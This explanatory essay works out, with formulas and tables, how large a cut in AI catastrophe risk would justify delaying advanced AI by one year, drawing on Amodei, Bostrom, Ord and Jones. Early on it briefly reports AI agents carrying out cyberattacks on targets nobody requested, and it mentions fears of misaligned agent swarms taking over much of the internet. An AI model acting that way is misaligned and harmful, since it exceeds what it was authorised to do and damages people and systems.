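# How large a cut in catastrophe risk would justify delaying AI by one year

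## What a year of delay costs and what it might buy

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring large benefits, such as faster economic growth and cures for common diseases, but it may also cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. A one-year delay would give researchers more time to make the technology safe, but the benefits would come later, and some people who would have enjoyed them would die first. Whether to delay depends largely on the *break-even risk reduction* (Δ*), which is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, at which a one-year delay is exactly as good as no delay. The delay is worth having if it lowers the risk by more than Δ*.

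This trade-off became a political issue in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down. He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" and they spent it on alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Elon Musk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a stop or a pause but repeated that the industry must slow down. Opponents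 point to what would be lost in a year of delay. A BBC analysis, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*, raised the worry that a slowdown could wreck Britain's plans for growth. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching…* (2026) complains of missed insights, late diagnoses and harm to patients. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that some 170,000 people die every day, and that advanced AI might save many of them. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, concedes much of this.

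### What counts as a year of delay

"One year of AI delay" means that the world deploys advanced AI one year later than it otherwise would. During that year, hospitals and laboratories keep working, today's AI stays in use, and the economy keeps growing at its usual pace. "Advanced" is a deliberately loose term for systems capable enough to transform medicine and economic growth, and therefore capable enough to be dangerous.

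*From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports Amodei's prediction that American growth will rise from about 2% a year to 10–15%. At the low end of that range, an economy that produces 100 today would produce 110 a year from now with AI on time, and 102 with a delay. The delay would cost 8, or about 7% of what output would have been. The break-even cut in risk depends heavily on whether that gap later closes, stays the same or keeps widening.

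The columnist in The Korea Times disputes that the gap would be nearly that large, calling such forecasts an illusion because AI will do little for care work, construction or hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking, where it could help a lot, make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so even doubling their productivity would raise total output by only about 20%. If that is right, a year's delay would sacrifice little output. But someone who expects so little of AI may also doubt that it could end civilisation, and so see little safety benefit in delaying it.

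AI can be delayed without being halted. Amodei insists that pacing does not mean an end to training or technical progress. If progress ran at half speed for two years, AI would finish that period one year behind where it would have been, which counts here as a one-year delay. But a rule that makes developers wait for some weeks need not delay AI by the same number of weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models this difference in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that if a company postponed a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of building a model) by six weeks while its other research continued, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. He thinks his model understates that delay a little. A rule that kept each new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would have a larger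 effect. His median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The distributions behind these medians are very wide, but a full year's delay would still be hard to achieve with any one measure.

The year of delay considered here applies to everyone. If only one company paused, its rivals would carry on, and the main effect might be to change who arrives first. Even a pause by all the leading firms would delay AI by less than its full length if others kept going. David Bellamy, a scientist at an institute in the United Arab Emirates that develops open-source AI, told reporters that its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). If the leaders stopped for a year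 and a follower six months behind kept its pace, it would catch up halfway through and then move ahead, so the world would gain six months. The gain might be somewhat larger, because a follower that learns from the leaders' models would slow down without them. A pause by one country has the same problem. Amodei's stated reasons against a pause include the danger that authoritarian states build AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an objection to America pausing alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party.

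A permanent ban differs even more from a one-year delay, and Bostrom's paper reaches different conclusions about bans and short delays. He first compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might have 1,400. Since 40 is about 3% of 1,400, launching would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone stayed below 97%. This comparison counts against a ban but is almost no help in judging a one-year delay. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary and assumes that safety work lowers the risk over time, the best wait is often months or a few years.

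A short moratorium could become a ban without anyone quite deciding on it, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause can go wrong. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks this likely because AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to regain once investors were scared off. Calculations that assume the delay ends after one year leave out this risk. Anyone who puts the risk at, say, 5% should include a 5% chance of a ban among the delay's expected harms.

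### What counts as catastrophe

Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. The second part covers futures in which people survive but can never recover, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Most formal work uses a simpler definition. Bostrom models the catastrophe as the immediate death of everyone, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose figures appear below, also models it as extinction. This simplification overstates what survivors of a ruined future would personally lose, because it counts them as dead when they would keep part of their own lives.

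Many terrible events fall short of this definition. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months of his September essay, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world would recover from that, so preventing it would not count as reducing the probability of catastrophe. It would still be a benefit of delay, and a break-even figure that ignores it is slightly too high.

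The *baseline risk*, p, is the probability of catastrophe without a delay. The running example sets it at 10%, a round number within the range that specialists give, though nobody has measured it. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. His own baseline is 1%. Amodei dislikes talk of a fixed probability because the danger depends on what people choose to do. It does, but we can still use a number, because the baseline is the chance of catastrophe given the choices people would make without the extra year.

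If a year of delay lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, the risk has fallen by one percentage point, or a tenth. Confusing the two measures leads to large errors, because "a 10% cut in risk" could mean a fall from 10% to 9% or from 10% to zero. The benefit should be measured in percentage points, since a one-point cut removes the same amount of danger whether the risk starts at 10% or 50%. The fraction is a better guide to how hard the cut is to achieve. To lower the risk by one point, safety researchers must eliminate a tenth of the danger if the risk starts at 10%, half if it starts at 2%, and all of it if it starts at 1%.

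### Putting a value on a risk

The rest of the argument uses four ideas from economics. The first is *expected value*: multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 10% chance of losing something worth 100 is an expected loss of 10, and at 9% the expected loss is 9. A small change in the probability of an enormous loss can therefore outweigh a moderate loss that is certain. Jones told Gilson (2026) that nobody needs to believe in a 90% chance of doom to want action, and that even at 1% people accept costs that are "economically large and meaningful". He compares this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a death rate of around 0.3%. He grants that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount, but the example does show that societies will give up a lot to avoid a risk that most people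 would have survived.

*Discounting* means giving less weight to welfare that comes later. At a *discount rate* (ρ) of 3% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 74% of the same benefit today, and one a century away for about 5%. Jones uses a rate of roughly 1% a year, at which the benefit a century away counts for about 37%. The rate here reflects only caring less about welfare because it comes later. Bostrom's model already includes the chance that people die before the benefit arrives, so he leaves that chance out of the rate to avoid counting it twice.

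*Diminishing marginal utility* means that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. On the utility curve Jones uses, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. This lowers the cost of delay, because much of what AI promises is more income for people who would be fairly comfortable anyway, whereas a catastrophe would take everything they have. The effect can be strong. An earlier paper by Jones asked how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In the online discussion *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth*, one reader cites his strictest answer, about 2%. To get it, one must assume that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but doesn't reduce mortality, and that the value of extra wealth falls very quickly as people get richer. Jones found that people should accept much larger risks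 if AI also saves lives.

Extra years of life may have diminishing value too, though this is less obvious. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that would double their remaining lifespan on heads and kill them immediately on tails. If every year counted equally, they should be indifferent to the bet.

To compare deaths with lost income, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, the total a population would pay to remove small risks of death that add up to one expected death. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, one death is expected. If each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk, the total is $10 million, about the figure that American government agencies use when they set safety rules. This is not the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person.

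That is more than average output per head in the United States, which Jones puts at around $85,000 a year. The sum can exceed a year's income because it protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones calculates that $10 million equals about 180 years of average American consumption. Spread evenly over 40 years, this makes each year of life worth four and a half years of consumption, and rather more if later years count for less. The running example values each year of life at six years of consumption.

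The figure is based on how people respond to small risks, so it is more reliable for a change of about one percentage point than for a much larger one. By the same arithmetic, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which most people could not pay. The figure also leaves out everyone not yet born, whose interests may matter far more than the rest of the calculation combined.

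If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability from 10% to 9% removes a 1% risk of death for every person alive, the same risk that the $100,000 would pay to remove. Amodei says that a year or two could reduce the danger "greatly". *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times, 2026) argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. Neither estimates the reduction in percentage points, and without an estimate it is impossible to tell whether a year's delay would reduce the risk enough to justify it.

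## The break-even formula and three kinds of loss

The break-even cut in risk is the one that makes the expected value of the future the same with a delay as without one. Let V be the value of the future if AI arrives on time and no catastrophe follows. People disagree about whether V should include all future generations or only the remaining lives of people alive today, and about whether to discount later welfare. The same formula works for all these views because it needs only fractions of V.

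The fraction ℓ is the share of V lost to a one-year delay, so a future that goes well after the delay is worth (1 − ℓ)V. The fraction d is the share of V that remains after a catastrophe, so a future with a catastrophe is worth dV. If the catastrophe kills everyone immediately, d is zero.

Without a delay, the future goes well with probability 1 − p and badly with probability p. Its expected value is

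(1 − p)V + p × dV

A delay that lowers the risk by Δ makes the good outcome more likely but slightly less valuable:

(1 − p + Δ)(1 − ℓ)V + (p − Δ) × dV

The delay breaks even when the two are equal. V then cancels, and so does p × d, which appears on both sides. That leaves

(1 − p)ℓ = Δ(1 − ℓ − d)

The left side is the expected cost of the delay and the right side its expected benefit, both as fractions of V. Dividing gives the break-even risk reduction:

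Δ* = (1 − p)ℓ / (1 − ℓ − d)

Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, a year's delay loses 1% of the future's value, and a catastrophe leaves nothing. Then Δ* is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.91 percentage points, so the delay is justified if it brings the risk below about 9.09%. If a good future is worth 100, going ahead now gives a 90% chance of 100, and waiting gives a 90.91% chance of 99 at the break-even risk. Both options have an expected value of 90.

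### What each term does

The formula includes 1 − p because the benefits lost to delay would have arrived only if AI went well. If AI was going to kill everyone, waiting a year postpones no cures. A higher baseline risk therefore lowers the threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, Δ* falls to 0.51 points at a baseline of 50%. At a baseline of 1%, it rises to a full point, so the delay would have to remove all of the risk to break even. When a catastrophe leaves nothing, a delay can be worthwhile only if ℓ is smaller than p. For example, a delay that removed a 10% risk but lost 12% of the future would not be worthwhile, even if it made AI perfectly safe.

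Within the range of risks that most specialists give, p has only a modest effect on the threshold. Doubling it from 10% to 20% lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.81 points. The threshold is far more sensitive to ℓ. If the delay loses 0.1% of the future's value instead of 1%, Δ* falls about tenfold, to 0.09 points. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to delay if they have different estimates of how much value the delay would lose.

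The denominator is the value of a good future that starts late minus the value of a ruined one. If a catastrophe leaves some value behind, preventing it gains less, so the threshold rises. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, suggests that an existential catastrophe could leave at most about a tenth of the future's value. With d at 0.1, the threshold in the worked example is 1.01 points, so treating d as zero makes little difference. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's chapter, points out that d could be much larger if AI systems replaced humanity and built a civilisation about as good as ours.

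Some futures would be worse than extinction, and for these d is negative. If a catastrophe would be as bad as the good future would be good, d is −1 and the threshold falls to 0.45 points. Someone who thinks several kinds of catastrophe are possible can average d across them, weighting each by its likelihood. If a catastrophe is equally likely to be extinction or a future with a d of −1, the average is −0.5 and the threshold is 0.60 points.

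The formula leaves out one small benefit of waiting. If the catastrophe happens anyway, people get another year of ordinary life first. So the true threshold is slightly lower than the formula implies.

### Three paths after a delay

So far we have assumed a value for ℓ. To calculate it, we need to know how a delay changes the future at every later date. Ord plots the value humanity achieves each year as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the loss from a delay is the area it removes. The three kinds of loss look different on this curve.

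A *time shift* moves the whole value curve one year later without changing its shape, so the value in any year is what it would otherwise have been the year before. Ord calls this a delay, the opposite of an *advancement*, in which all kinds of progress move forward together.

The match is close but imperfect. Sliding the curve leaves a gap at the start, which Ord fills with a flat line at today's level, but the ordinary economy would keep growing during a year of AI delay. In the earlier example, output after a year is 110 with AI and 102 without it. If output then grows at 10% a year in both cases, the delayed economy stays about nine and a half months behind, so a full year's shift somewhat overstates the loss of output.

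After a *permanent level loss*, output or welfare grows at its old rate but is lower by the same fraction at every later date. On a graph, the curve is scaled down vertically, with its timing unchanged. Ord calls this a *diminution*, the opposite of an *enhancement*, which makes every moment better by a fixed percentage.

That match holds only when welfare itself falls by a fixed percentage. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, a 2% cut in income subtracts the same amount of welfare from rich and poor alike, so the curve moves down by a fixed distance. Ord uses *loss* in a narrow sense for this downward shift, the opposite of what he calls a *gain*. On the more sharply curved utility function that Jones uses, the same cut subtracts less welfare as people get richer, and none of Ord's categories fits.

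After a *permanent growth-rate loss*, output grows more slowly for ever, so the delayed and undelayed curves start together and then spread apart without limit. The nearest of Ord's categories is a slow-down, the opposite of a *speed-up*. A slow-down stretches the curve to the right, so that what would have taken 100 years takes 101, and what would have taken 1,000 takes 1,010. While growth is exponential, this is the same as a lower growth rate, so growth of 2% a year becomes about 1.98%. But if the curve eventually flattens out, a slow-down only makes the plateau arrive later, and the gap between the curves closes. Under a permanent growth-rate loss, the gap by definition keeps widening.

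The table shows an economy that produces 100 today and would otherwise grow at 2% a year. The time shift is one year without growth.

| Path of output | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 121.9 | 269.2 | 724.5 |
| Time shift of one year | 119.5 | 263.9 | 710.3 |
| Permanent level loss of 2% | 119.5 | 263.8 | 710.0 |
| Growth of 1.9% instead of 2% | 120.7 | 256.3 | 656.8 |

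Cutting growth by 0.1 percentage points looks like the smallest of the three losses after ten years, but by year 100 it is by far the largest, with output more than 9% lower.

Ord argues that a permanent effect is hard to claim because many improvements would have happened sooner or later anyway, so bringing one about early only changes when it happens. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who first adopted it probably advanced history without permanently changing its pace. Likewise, if AI arrives a year late and then does everything it would have done, the result is a time shift. The delay would cause a lasting loss of level or growth only if it destroyed something that later progress couldn't replace. A permanent ban might do so, and Ord classes it as a slow-down when people choose never to pursue a development that would have sped up progress.

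The length of the future affects ℓ differently for each kind of loss. If every later year is 1% less valuable, ℓ is 1% whether the future lasts a century or a million years. With a growth-rate loss, ℓ keeps rising for as long as growth continues. Ord finds that the cost of a time shift depends on how valuable humanity's present and final years are, and hardly at all on how many years lie between them, so the cost is a smaller fraction of the total when the future is longer. Ord also argues, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, that whether a time shift is a cost at all depends on how humanity ends.

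### When a lost year becomes a permanent loss

The time shift and the level loss in the table give almost identical figures because growth is exponential. If output grows at a constant rate g, its level at time t is proportional to e^(gt). After a one-year halt, the level is proportional to e^(g(t − 1)), which equals e^(−g) × e^(gt). The factor e^(−g) is constant and, for small g, is about 1 − g, so a one-year delay lowers output at every later time by a fraction of about g. Ord writes that an advancement on such a path "would act just like an enhancement".

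A one-year halt and a permanent level loss have different effects when the growth rate changes. After a one-year halt, the gap between the delayed and undelayed economies at any date is roughly the undelayed economy's growth over the previous year. If growth is 2%, the delayed economy is 2% behind. If growth later rises to 10%, the gap widens to about 9%, and if growth then slows to 1%, the gap shrinks to 1%. A permanent level loss of 2% stays at 2% throughout.

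The three kinds of loss also have different effects if output has a ceiling. Suppose output in the table can never exceed 269, the level it reaches in year 50 without a delay. After a time shift, the economy reaches the ceiling in year 51, and the delay has no effect on output from then on. After a permanent level loss, output stays near 264 forever. With growth of 1.9%, the economy reaches the ceiling about two and a half years late, so this growth-rate loss would not be permanent.

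Growth might instead end on a particular date, whatever level it has reached, perhaps because the population starts to shrink and people stop inventing new things. An economy that had lost a year of growth before that date would never make it up, and would remain about 2% poorer. The delay would no longer be a pure time shift, because the end of growth would not have moved with everything else. The loss from delay therefore depends on why growth stops as well as whether it does.

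Ord doubts that the value of human life can grow exponentially over very long periods. He suggests that if our descendants spread through space, physical limits might allow value to grow with the cube of time, as the volume they occupy expands. A one-year delay would then leave them about 3% behind after 100 years but only 0.3% behind after 1,000, and the proportional loss would keep shrinking toward zero as value grew.

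This explains much of the apparent disagreement about the harm from a delay. Some people say it loses one year out of a very long future, and others say it loses 2% of everything people will ever produce. Both describe the same path if growth is exponential and endless, but the first group is right if output reaches a plateau. If growth continues endlessly at 2% and value rises in step with output, the threshold in the running example is 1.8 percentage points. At 10% growth it is 9 points, nearly all of the baseline risk. But if value soon reaches a plateau that lasts a thousand years, and later years count as much as early ones, a one-year delay loses at most about 0.1% of the total and the threshold is below 0.1 points. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how long growth continues, which people arguing about a delay rarely discuss.

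### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes one decision-maker whose only choice is whether to delay AI by a year. Bostrom says his own model treats timing like a knob, although nobody controls it. A real delay could have side effects. He suggests that a pause exempting national security might push AI work into the military, and that faster chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause, causing a dangerous jump in progress when it ends. Δ must include such effects, so it is the *net* fall in risk. If safety research removes 1.5 points of risk and a badly designed pause adds one, the net fall is only half a point, too little to pass the test in the worked example.

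Assuming a single decision-maker also obscures conflicts of interest. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it goes wrong, while people who are young and comfortable are harmed less by waiting. These groups therefore have different values of ℓ and different thresholds. Combining the thresholds into one figure requires a judgement about whose losses matter most. In Bostrom's view, giving extra weight to the worst-off would raise the threshold, because they tend to lose the most from a delay.

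The formula also treats the probabilities as known. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) objects that we have no reliable estimates of them for the release of new AI models. He thinks the risk is well above 10% and that developers should have to show that it is lower before they deploy. But the formula can still be used when the risk is uncertain. If ℓ and d stay the same, we can use the average of the risks we consider possible. Bostrom treats seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Their average is 50%, which would give a threshold of 0.51 points.

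The formula leaves out what developers could learn while they wait. Bostrom adds safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A delay that developers can shorten or extend is worth more than a fixed one-year delay, so a smaller cut in risk would justify it.

Another worry is that the calculation can multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes such figures seriously but is reluctant to rely on them alone, since decision theorists still disagree about how to handle them. The worry is minor if the threshold is about one percentage point, but serious if the future is so large that cutting the risk by one in a billion would seem to justify a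 year's delay.

Finally, the formula assumes that we can add benefits and harms together. Ord's framework requires that we can measure value, at least roughly, and assign it to particular times. Many theories allow this, but some do not, such as the view that what matters is the average welfare of everyone who will ever live. Ord adds that his framework does not cover parts of morality that are not about value, such as personal freedoms or rules that nobody may break.

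### Imposing a risk and withholding a benefit

Adding up deaths treats a death that AI causes and a death that AI would have prevented as equal losses. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) describes the common view that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it, other things being equal. On this view, a company that launches an AI that kills people does something worse than a company that waits a year while people die of diseases its AI might have cured.

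Someone who accepts this can give imposed harms a weight, w, greater than one. Each point of risk removed then counts w times as much, and the threshold becomes Δ*/w. With a weight of 10, the threshold in the worked example falls from 0.91 points to 0.09. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* describes a principle on which killing one person to save three is wrong but killing one to save billions is permissible, because the benefit is then large enough relative to the harm. The weight is hard to choose because this principle only places it somewhere between three and several billion.

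The weight should also apply only to the part of the catastrophe that counts as harm. Killing existing people clearly harms them, but it is much less clear that preventing future people from existing harms anyone. If the lives of existing people make up half of the loss, a weight of 10 on that half makes the whole loss count 5.5 times as much, and the threshold is about 0.17 points.

Whether to apply the weight also depends on who causes the delay. A developer who chooses to wait withholds a benefit, while a government that forbids developers to proceed is closer to someone who stops a rescuer from reaching a drowning person, which most people would call doing harm. A regulator therefore has less reason than a company to apply the weight, even though the same people live or die in both cases.

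Giving extra weight to harms causes problems if the weight applies to every distant effect of an action. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that ordinary constraints on doing harm, combined with plausible assumptions about the long-run effects of everyday actions, imply that we should do as little as possible. Even a short drive changes countless later events, harming some people and helping others. If the harms count extra, staying at home always looks better. MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept, in practice, a demanding duty to do good with a focus on the long term. Anyone who wants to keep the extra weight has to explain why it applies to the risk from AI but not to the remote effects of a short drive. That seems possible, since developers can foresee the danger and are knowingly creating it, but the explanation would also have to cover foreseeable harms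 from the delay.

Other people set a limit on the risk they would accept, rather than trading risk against years of delay. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Someone with that limit who faced a 10% risk would want to wait until it fell by eight percentage points, however many years that took. Häggström warns against applying the limit separately to each new model, because the risks accumulate. At 2% each, 35 releases would be more likely than not to end in extinction.

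A different objection concerns consent. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse. But the example shows little about consent, because comparing the expected loss with the expected gain also leads to refusal. For a typical passenger, who might have 40 years left, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of about five months, which is tens of thousands of times the five minutes saved. Consent makes a difference only when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss and the people exposed to the risk still refuse.

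Häggström expects that with AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. If he is right, Bostrom's figures overvalue very long lives, and a smaller ℓ would correct that. The rest of his objection is about consent, which changing a number cannot address. Häggström concedes that giving every person a veto would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Someone who shares that view would treat consent as a condition for launching. The people asked to consent would still need to know how much they would lose from a year's delay and how much safer it would make them.

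## Delay as a pure postponement

After a pure postponement, the world reaches every later stage one year late. This can make the future less valuable if we give less weight to later welfare, or if the future ends on a set date, so that a late start leaves less time at the best stage. If we discount later welfare at 2% a year, the break-even cut in risk in the running example is about 0.8 percentage points. If we don't discount, the break-even cut depends on what eventually ends humanity's future, and it can be below zero.

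### The time-shift formula

Suppose people's welfare today is worth 1 a year. If AI goes well, it raises welfare to k a year forever. If it goes badly, everyone dies as soon as AI arrives and welfare is zero from then on. In the running example, k is 2. Because of diminishing marginal utility, doubling welfare is a much bigger improvement than doubling incomes.

At a discount rate of 2%, an endless stream of 2 a year is worth 2/0.02, or 100. With AI on time and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the future is worth 90 in expectation. If AI comes a year late, people first get a year of ordinary life, worth 0.99 after discounting. The good future that may follow is worth 98.02 today, because it starts a year later. To bring the total back to 90, the chance of a good outcome must rise from 90% to 90.81%, so the break-even risk reduction is 0.81 percentage points.

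In symbols, the delay breaks even when

(1 − p)k/ρ = (1 − e^(−ρ))/ρ + e^(−ρ)(1 − p + Δ)k/ρ

The left side is the value of going ahead now. On the right are the year of ordinary life and the postponed gamble. Rearranging gives

Δ* = (e^ρ − 1)[(1 − p) − 1/k]

The term e^ρ − 1, which is close to ρ for small discount rates, is the loss from waiting a year for something good. The factor 1 − p plays the same role as in the general formula. The last term, 1/k, is the value of the extra year of ordinary life relative to a year of life with AI, and it partly compensates for the wait. The general formula does not account for people getting that extra year even if the catastrophe follows, so it would give 0.90 points here instead of 0.81.

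The next table keeps the 10% baseline risk and the 2% discount rate, and varies how much AI improves life.

| Yearly welfare with AI (k) | Break-even risk reduction, in points |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 1.80 |
| No limit | 1.82 |

As k grows, the threshold levels off at about 1.8 points, which is the discount rate times the chance that AI goes well. Greater benefits from AI make delay a greater loss, but they also make safety more valuable, because a catastrophe would destroy a better future. Someone who expects a thousandfold improvement therefore has only slightly more reason to hurry than someone who expects a tenfold one, although people often treat enormous benefits as a reason to rush. If k is below about 1.11, the threshold is negative, because an improvement of less than 11% isn't worth a 10% risk of losing everything.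 Waiting is then better even if it makes AI no safer.

The formula holds however welfare changes after AI arrives, as long as k is average welfare from then on, with later years given less weight at the discount rate. If AI changed nothing for ten years and then tripled welfare, k would be about 2.6 and the threshold about 1.05 points.

### With no discounting, the end date matters

Most moral philosophers, including Ord, reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later. With ρ at zero, the time-shift formula gives a threshold of zero, because one year is 0% of an infinite future. But humanity's future is presumably finite, so losing a year of it may reduce its total value.

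Consider first a *fixed end date*, T years from now, that nothing people do can change. With AI on time, a good future consists of T years at welfare k. With a delay, it consists of one year at 1 followed by T − 1 years at k. The delay replaces one very good year with an ordinary one, and the threshold is

Δ* = [(1 − p) − 1/k]/(T − 1)

which is about 0.4/T in the running example. For a future of a century, that is 0.4 points, the same as for an endless future discounted at 1% a year. A longer future makes a catastrophe worse, but it doesn't make the delay any more costly, so the threshold falls as T rises.

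With a *moving end date*, the end comes one year later if AI comes one year later. People then get the ordinary year as an addition, and a good future still has its full T years at k. The threshold becomes

Δ* = −1/(kT)

For a century-long future, the required cut is minus half a percentage point, so the delay would be worth having even if it raised the risk by slightly less than that. The baseline risk no longer appears in the formula because people gain the same ordinary year whether AI then goes well or badly.

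| Length of a good future | Threshold with a fixed end date | Threshold with a moving end date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.40 points | −0.50 points |
| 1,000 years | 0.04 points | −0.05 points |
| 1 million years | 0.00004 points | −0.00005 points |
| 1 billion years | 0.00000004 points | −0.00000005 points |

Ord says that a typical species lasts about a million years and that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion. He reaches much the same figure for a million-year future by a different method, finding that bringing all progress forward by a year would be about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term dangers. In a discussion of the chapter, he grants that speeding up AI might speed up nearly everything else, but still thinks cutting the risk by 0.0001% would be easier than bringing AI forward by a year.

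Over such long futures, both thresholds are so close to zero that the difference between them hardly matters to a decision about AI, because almost any real reduction in risk would justify the delay. The end date matters more when the future is short, or when the question is whether progress is worth hurrying for its own sake, which is the question the argument comes from.

### Ord's argument about advancing progress

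In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that the usual case for advancing all kinds of progress by a year overlooks humanity's eventual end. The usual case is that life has been getting better, so reaching each stage a year early would make people better off at almost every later date.

Let A be the coming year, B everything from then until humanity's end, and C the year that would have followed if humanity had not ended when it did. By default, people get A and B. If they skip ahead a year and the end date is fixed, they get B and C. They trade a year at today's quality of life for a year at the final level, which is a gain if life keeps improving. But if the end also comes a year early, they get only B, so they lose A without gaining C.

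Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but will "just hear the same music minus one good song". A delay is like playing one more early track before going on. The listener gains a song if they can stay to the end of the album, but if someone will switch off the music at midnight, they hear the extra track in place of the last one, which would have been better.

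Ord suspects that economists have overlooked this because their models usually let progress continue forever. In such a model, every year can gain improvements brought forward from the next, and there is no final year to lose out. He finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme. His result holds on any view about the value of creating people that treats a future with lower total and average wellbeing as worse.

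Discounting also makes it matter less whether a delay moves the date at which humanity ends. One of the first replies from supporters of progress, in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, was that Ord seemed to assume a discount rate of zero. He does, and the assumption makes a large difference. At a 2% discount rate, the running example gives a threshold of 0.94 points for a century-long future with a fixed end date and 0.65 points with a moving one. For a 500-year future, both thresholds are 0.81 points, because an extra year that far away counts for almost nothing. A person who discounts can therefore ignore how humanity ends if the end is a few centuries away. Ord replies that the case for hurrying would then rest on impatience and amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

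He doesn't claim that faster progress is bad, and he calls himself a natural optimist and an advocate of progress. He concludes that advocates need an argument about how humanity will end, which they can't get from their historical evidence about rising living standards.

### What might end the future

Some possible ends would come on the same date however fast people make progress. Ord counts the sun making the Earth uninhabitable and an asteroid collision among these. He says the dates of other ends would move with progress, such as nuclear war, resources that run out early, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. He thinks both kinds are plausible and does not say which is more likely.

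We don't have to know which it will be in order to calculate. If q is the chance that the end date is fixed, and a good future lasts about T years either way, the threshold is roughly

Δ* = [q(1 − p) − 1/k]/T

In the running example, the threshold is positive only if q is above 56%. At even odds and with a century to go, it is about −0.05 points. But if AI makes life ten times better, q only has to be above 11%, and at even odds the threshold is 0.35 points. Ord makes the same point about progress in general, arguing that a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough to make faster progress good in expectation if the final years are ten times as good as present ones. He considers this a promising way to defend the usual view.

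*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* develops that reply. A civilisation that destroys itself probably governed itself badly, ended early and did not spread far, so it probably achieved much less than one that lasted until something external stopped it. Most of the value at stake would then lie in futures with fixed end dates, where faster progress is good. The point about spreading is sound, because a civilisation spread across many worlds has more to lose in its final year. The point about lasting longer is weaker, because a delay still removes only one final year, however many years came before it.

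A long and very good future also makes an AI catastrophe much worse, which brings the threshold back down. Suppose two good futures are equally likely. One has a fixed end date in 10,000 years and a welfare of 10 a year. In the other, people destroy themselves after a century at a welfare of 2 a year, and a delay would postpone that date. Nearly all the value is in the first future, and the threshold is positive, as *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* would predict, but it is only about 0.007 percentage points. So the argument may show that a delay loses value, but it also implies that a very small gain in safety would make up for that loss.

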